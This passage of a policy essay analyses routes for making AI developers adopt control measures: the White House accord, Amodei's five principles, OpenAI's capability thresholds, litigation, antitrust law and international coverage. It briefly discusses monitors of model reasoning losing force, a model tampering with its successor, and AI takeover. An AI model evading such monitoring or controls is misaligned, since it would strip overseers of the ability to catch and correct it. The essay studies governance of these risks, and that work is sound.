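The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It creates no penalties and puts no agency in charge, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and no company has to publish the results. A board committee must see that problems get fixed, but the accord doesn't specify what the committee should do about a serious one.

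Secrecy is a particular weakness of the accord. If control costs each company $2 billion, as in the earlier example, a voluntary agreement can last only if the companies can see that their rivals are keeping to it. Unpublished audits by auditors each company chooses won't show them that. The signatories promise to meet regularly to develop standards, which could help. They also accept that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety, according to Basu.

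### Amodei's five principles

On November 30, in the essay that announced Anthropic's training delay, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) gives a full summary:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests.
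- Evaluators with employee-like access would work inside each company.
- A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.
- The government could block the training or use of a model if its capabilities passed certain limits without matching progress on safeguards.

According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, the evaluators would judge whether a company's risk controls were adequate and confirm that they worked as described. That is close to a direct check on AI control. Together with the duty to assess internal use, it would fill much of the gap in existing law.

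The waiting period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would keep the cycle of AI building better AI from accelerating out of control. Its effect depends on how quickly new models follow one another, and Anthropic has recently finished an internal model about every 40 days. If each model were used mainly to build the next, a 60-day wait would lengthen that cycle to 100 days, and a 90-day wait to 130. As with Anthropic's own 14-day wait, the real effect would be smaller because research could continue with older models.

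A waiting period gives people time to catch a model that would tamper with its successor, but it does not require them to check for one. A non-adopter could leave the model idle for 60 days, learn nothing about it and then start using it without monitoring. The waiting period is therefore not much use for control without the testing and the evaluators.

Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. This is in tension with Anthropic's draft bill, which CNA says would override some state laws, including California's. Anthropic had written in June that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's own framework.

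Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would prevent developers from building models too strong for any control measures to contain, but they would still need control for models below that limit.

### OpenAI's statement of the same day

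Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their statement on November 30 too. They proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. They would apply even to a perfectly aligned AI, because an AI far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control.

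OpenAI proposes to measure capability mainly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. Companies' scores would be comparable only if they calculated perplexity on the same text in the same way. Later stages of training can also make a model much more capable without improving its perplexity, so the other evaluations would matter a great deal.

The test for passing the first threshold is the part most relevant to control, because it would focus on whether people can still monitor what models do. A developer without working monitors would have to stop there. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman don't suggest where the threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

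They also leave open whether the standards would be law. In July, OpenAI opposed direct government regulation of models and wanted independent industry bodies to review developers' safety practices, according to Inc. Russia. By September, Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. An industry body could update its tests more easily than Congress could, but without legal backing it couldn't compel a developer that refused to join.

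### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Foreseeability matters because companies are generally liable for harm they should have expected and failed to take reasonable care to prevent. A New York Times investigation, described by Basu, may support the state's case. It found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the hacking started.

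A win for California could affect developers that no safety law covers. Courts judging whether a company took reasonable care often look at what others in its industry do. If several developers run serious control measures, one that doesn't will find its choice harder to defend, and each additional adopter increases that legal risk. But the court could reject the state's theory or rule narrowly, and it has had the case for only a few weeks.

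Liability works less well for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth. Suppose a catastrophe would do $50 trillion in damage, and the company responsible is worth $1 trillion. Control that cut the chance of catastrophe from 4% to 1% would save the world an expected $1.5 trillion, but it would save the company at most $30 billion in expected damages, or 2% of the benefit. After a successful AI takeover, there might be no courts to award damages.

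Amodei thinks AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with safety laws, but that liability is not enough by itself. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

### What can developers legally agree on?

Developers could try to set a standard among themselves, but competition law limits what they can agree to. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models by three months, a court might treat that as an agreement to restrict output, one of the most serious violations.

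A safety motive isn't necessarily a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding was reasonable because such bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept an argument that competition itself was harmful.

Courts are more tolerant of technical standards, and usually weigh their benefits against any harm to competition. An agreement on how to test monitors, or to share incident reports, should therefore be much safer legally than an agreement on release dates. An agreement among all the companies to boycott suppliers that deal with a non-adopter would be riskier. OpenAI's proposed limits could also create legal risk if companies set them privately, because the companies would be agreeing on how good their products may become.

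Altman said in July that any slowdown needed a mechanism that did not look like collusion or shut out competitors. Two months later he said that developers need not wait for an antitrust exemption to start giving the public confidence in their safety. This is largely true of control, because each company can install monitors without consulting anyone. Companies can also lobby together for a law, and complying with it would not be an agreement among them to compete less.

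### Would a mandate make things worse?

Control is a young field, and a law could make companies keep using measures that have stopped working. For example, a law requiring them to monitor models' written reasoning might achieve little as models learn to solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. Congress would probably be slow to amend such a law. Amodei's June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes politics as slow-moving.

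National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests would stay relevant longer than detailed technical rules. Congress could write that duty into law and let an agency update the tests. The drawback is that much more would depend on how competent the agency is.

A general duty is also easier to satisfy with paperwork. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. He adds that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its real safety policy. An innocent explanation is that Anthropic's policy covers only its most central measures and leaves other legal duties to separate documents, but the worry about gaming is still reasonable. The best protection is probably to grade companies on something they can't write themselves, such as how often an outside team gets past their safeguards. An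 agency would have to choose the team, because companies would look for a lenient one.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that regulating companies with large legal teams lets those companies write the rules and keep others out. He also argues that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would control it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports both objections.

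Revenue and spending thresholds partly address the first complaint because they exempt smaller startups. But a challenger that grew large enough to threaten the leaders would face the full burden, and the leaders would have had years to shape the tests.

Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's order and allow only Commerce to start the process. The government faced looser limits in June, when it used powers designed for exports. A clear law could therefore make officials more accountable, provided it also removed or restricted those older powers.

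The most powerful political objection to a mandate is that it could shrink the American lead over China. Trump says the race will have a winner and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If a mandate slowed American developers by 10%, or about five weeks a year, and nothing else changed, a six-month lead would last roughly five years. A 60-to-90-day wait could use up much more of the lead, perhaps two or three months at the first generation alone.

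Amodei wants to slow China down as well. He wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access to data centers and protect model weights, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He has asked Congress to pass three bills on export controls. Slowing China would make it easier for the United States to mandate control at home, but it would not make any Chinese developer safer, and it might make China less willing to agree to common rules.

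### Which non-adopters could each route reach?

| Route | US company | Chinese company | User who modifies an open-weight model | Secret state project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state or federal law | Yes | Only if it does business there | Hardly | Only a US project, if Congress includes it |
| EU AI Act | If it sells in the EU | If it sells in the EU | Rarely | No |
| White House Accord | Signatories, without penalties | No | No | No |
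| Lawsuits | Yes, usually after harm | If it has assets a court can reach | Only if someone can identify the user | Rarely |
| Chip export controls | Not designed to | Slow it down | No | Slow down a foreign one |
| Treaty with inspections | Yes | If China joins | Indirectly | Partly |

A careless American company is the easiest kind of frontier developer to regulate. It has bank accounts, as well as offices and data centers that inspectors can visit, and moving abroad would be slow and conspicuous. Federal law could make such a company adopt control even if the company never released its best model.

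If three of the five developers in the earlier example are American and the law makes all three adopt control, the total risk falls from 13.4% to 9.0%, which is about half the reduction universal adoption would bring. On these assumptions, an American mandate would be well worth having, but most of the remaining risk would come from the two developers it didn't cover.

A Chinese company that sells in Europe or the United States has to follow local rules for what it sells there. European and American regulators could not easily inspect the models it uses in China, so requiring control of those models would take Chinese law or an agreement with China. Anthropic wants countries to harmonize their standards, including how much evidence they require, so that countries don't compete by weakening them. In the scenario *AI 2040*, international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation,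 but *How to pace the US frontier*, also from the AI Futures Project, suggests that it may be good to start with domestic rules. American rules that work would at least give negotiators something specific to offer and copy.

Governments have to regulate open-weight models before release, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. Thresholds designed to spare small companies also exempt these users. Under the European Commission's guidelines, people who modify a model generally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power that trained the original, and most modifications use far less. Governments could forbid developers to publish the weights of models that are dangerous without control, or make cloud companies check who is renting large numbers of chips, but neither would recall copies people have already downloaded.

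A secret state project could ignore all of these rules. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes, and governments are usually immune from lawsuits over such work. A treaty could let inspectors count chips and look for hidden data centers, though they might miss a small project. Legislatures have more power over their own government's secret projects than over foreign ones. Congress could make control a condition of funding an American project and have evaluators with security clearances attack its safeguards, without publishing anything about the model.
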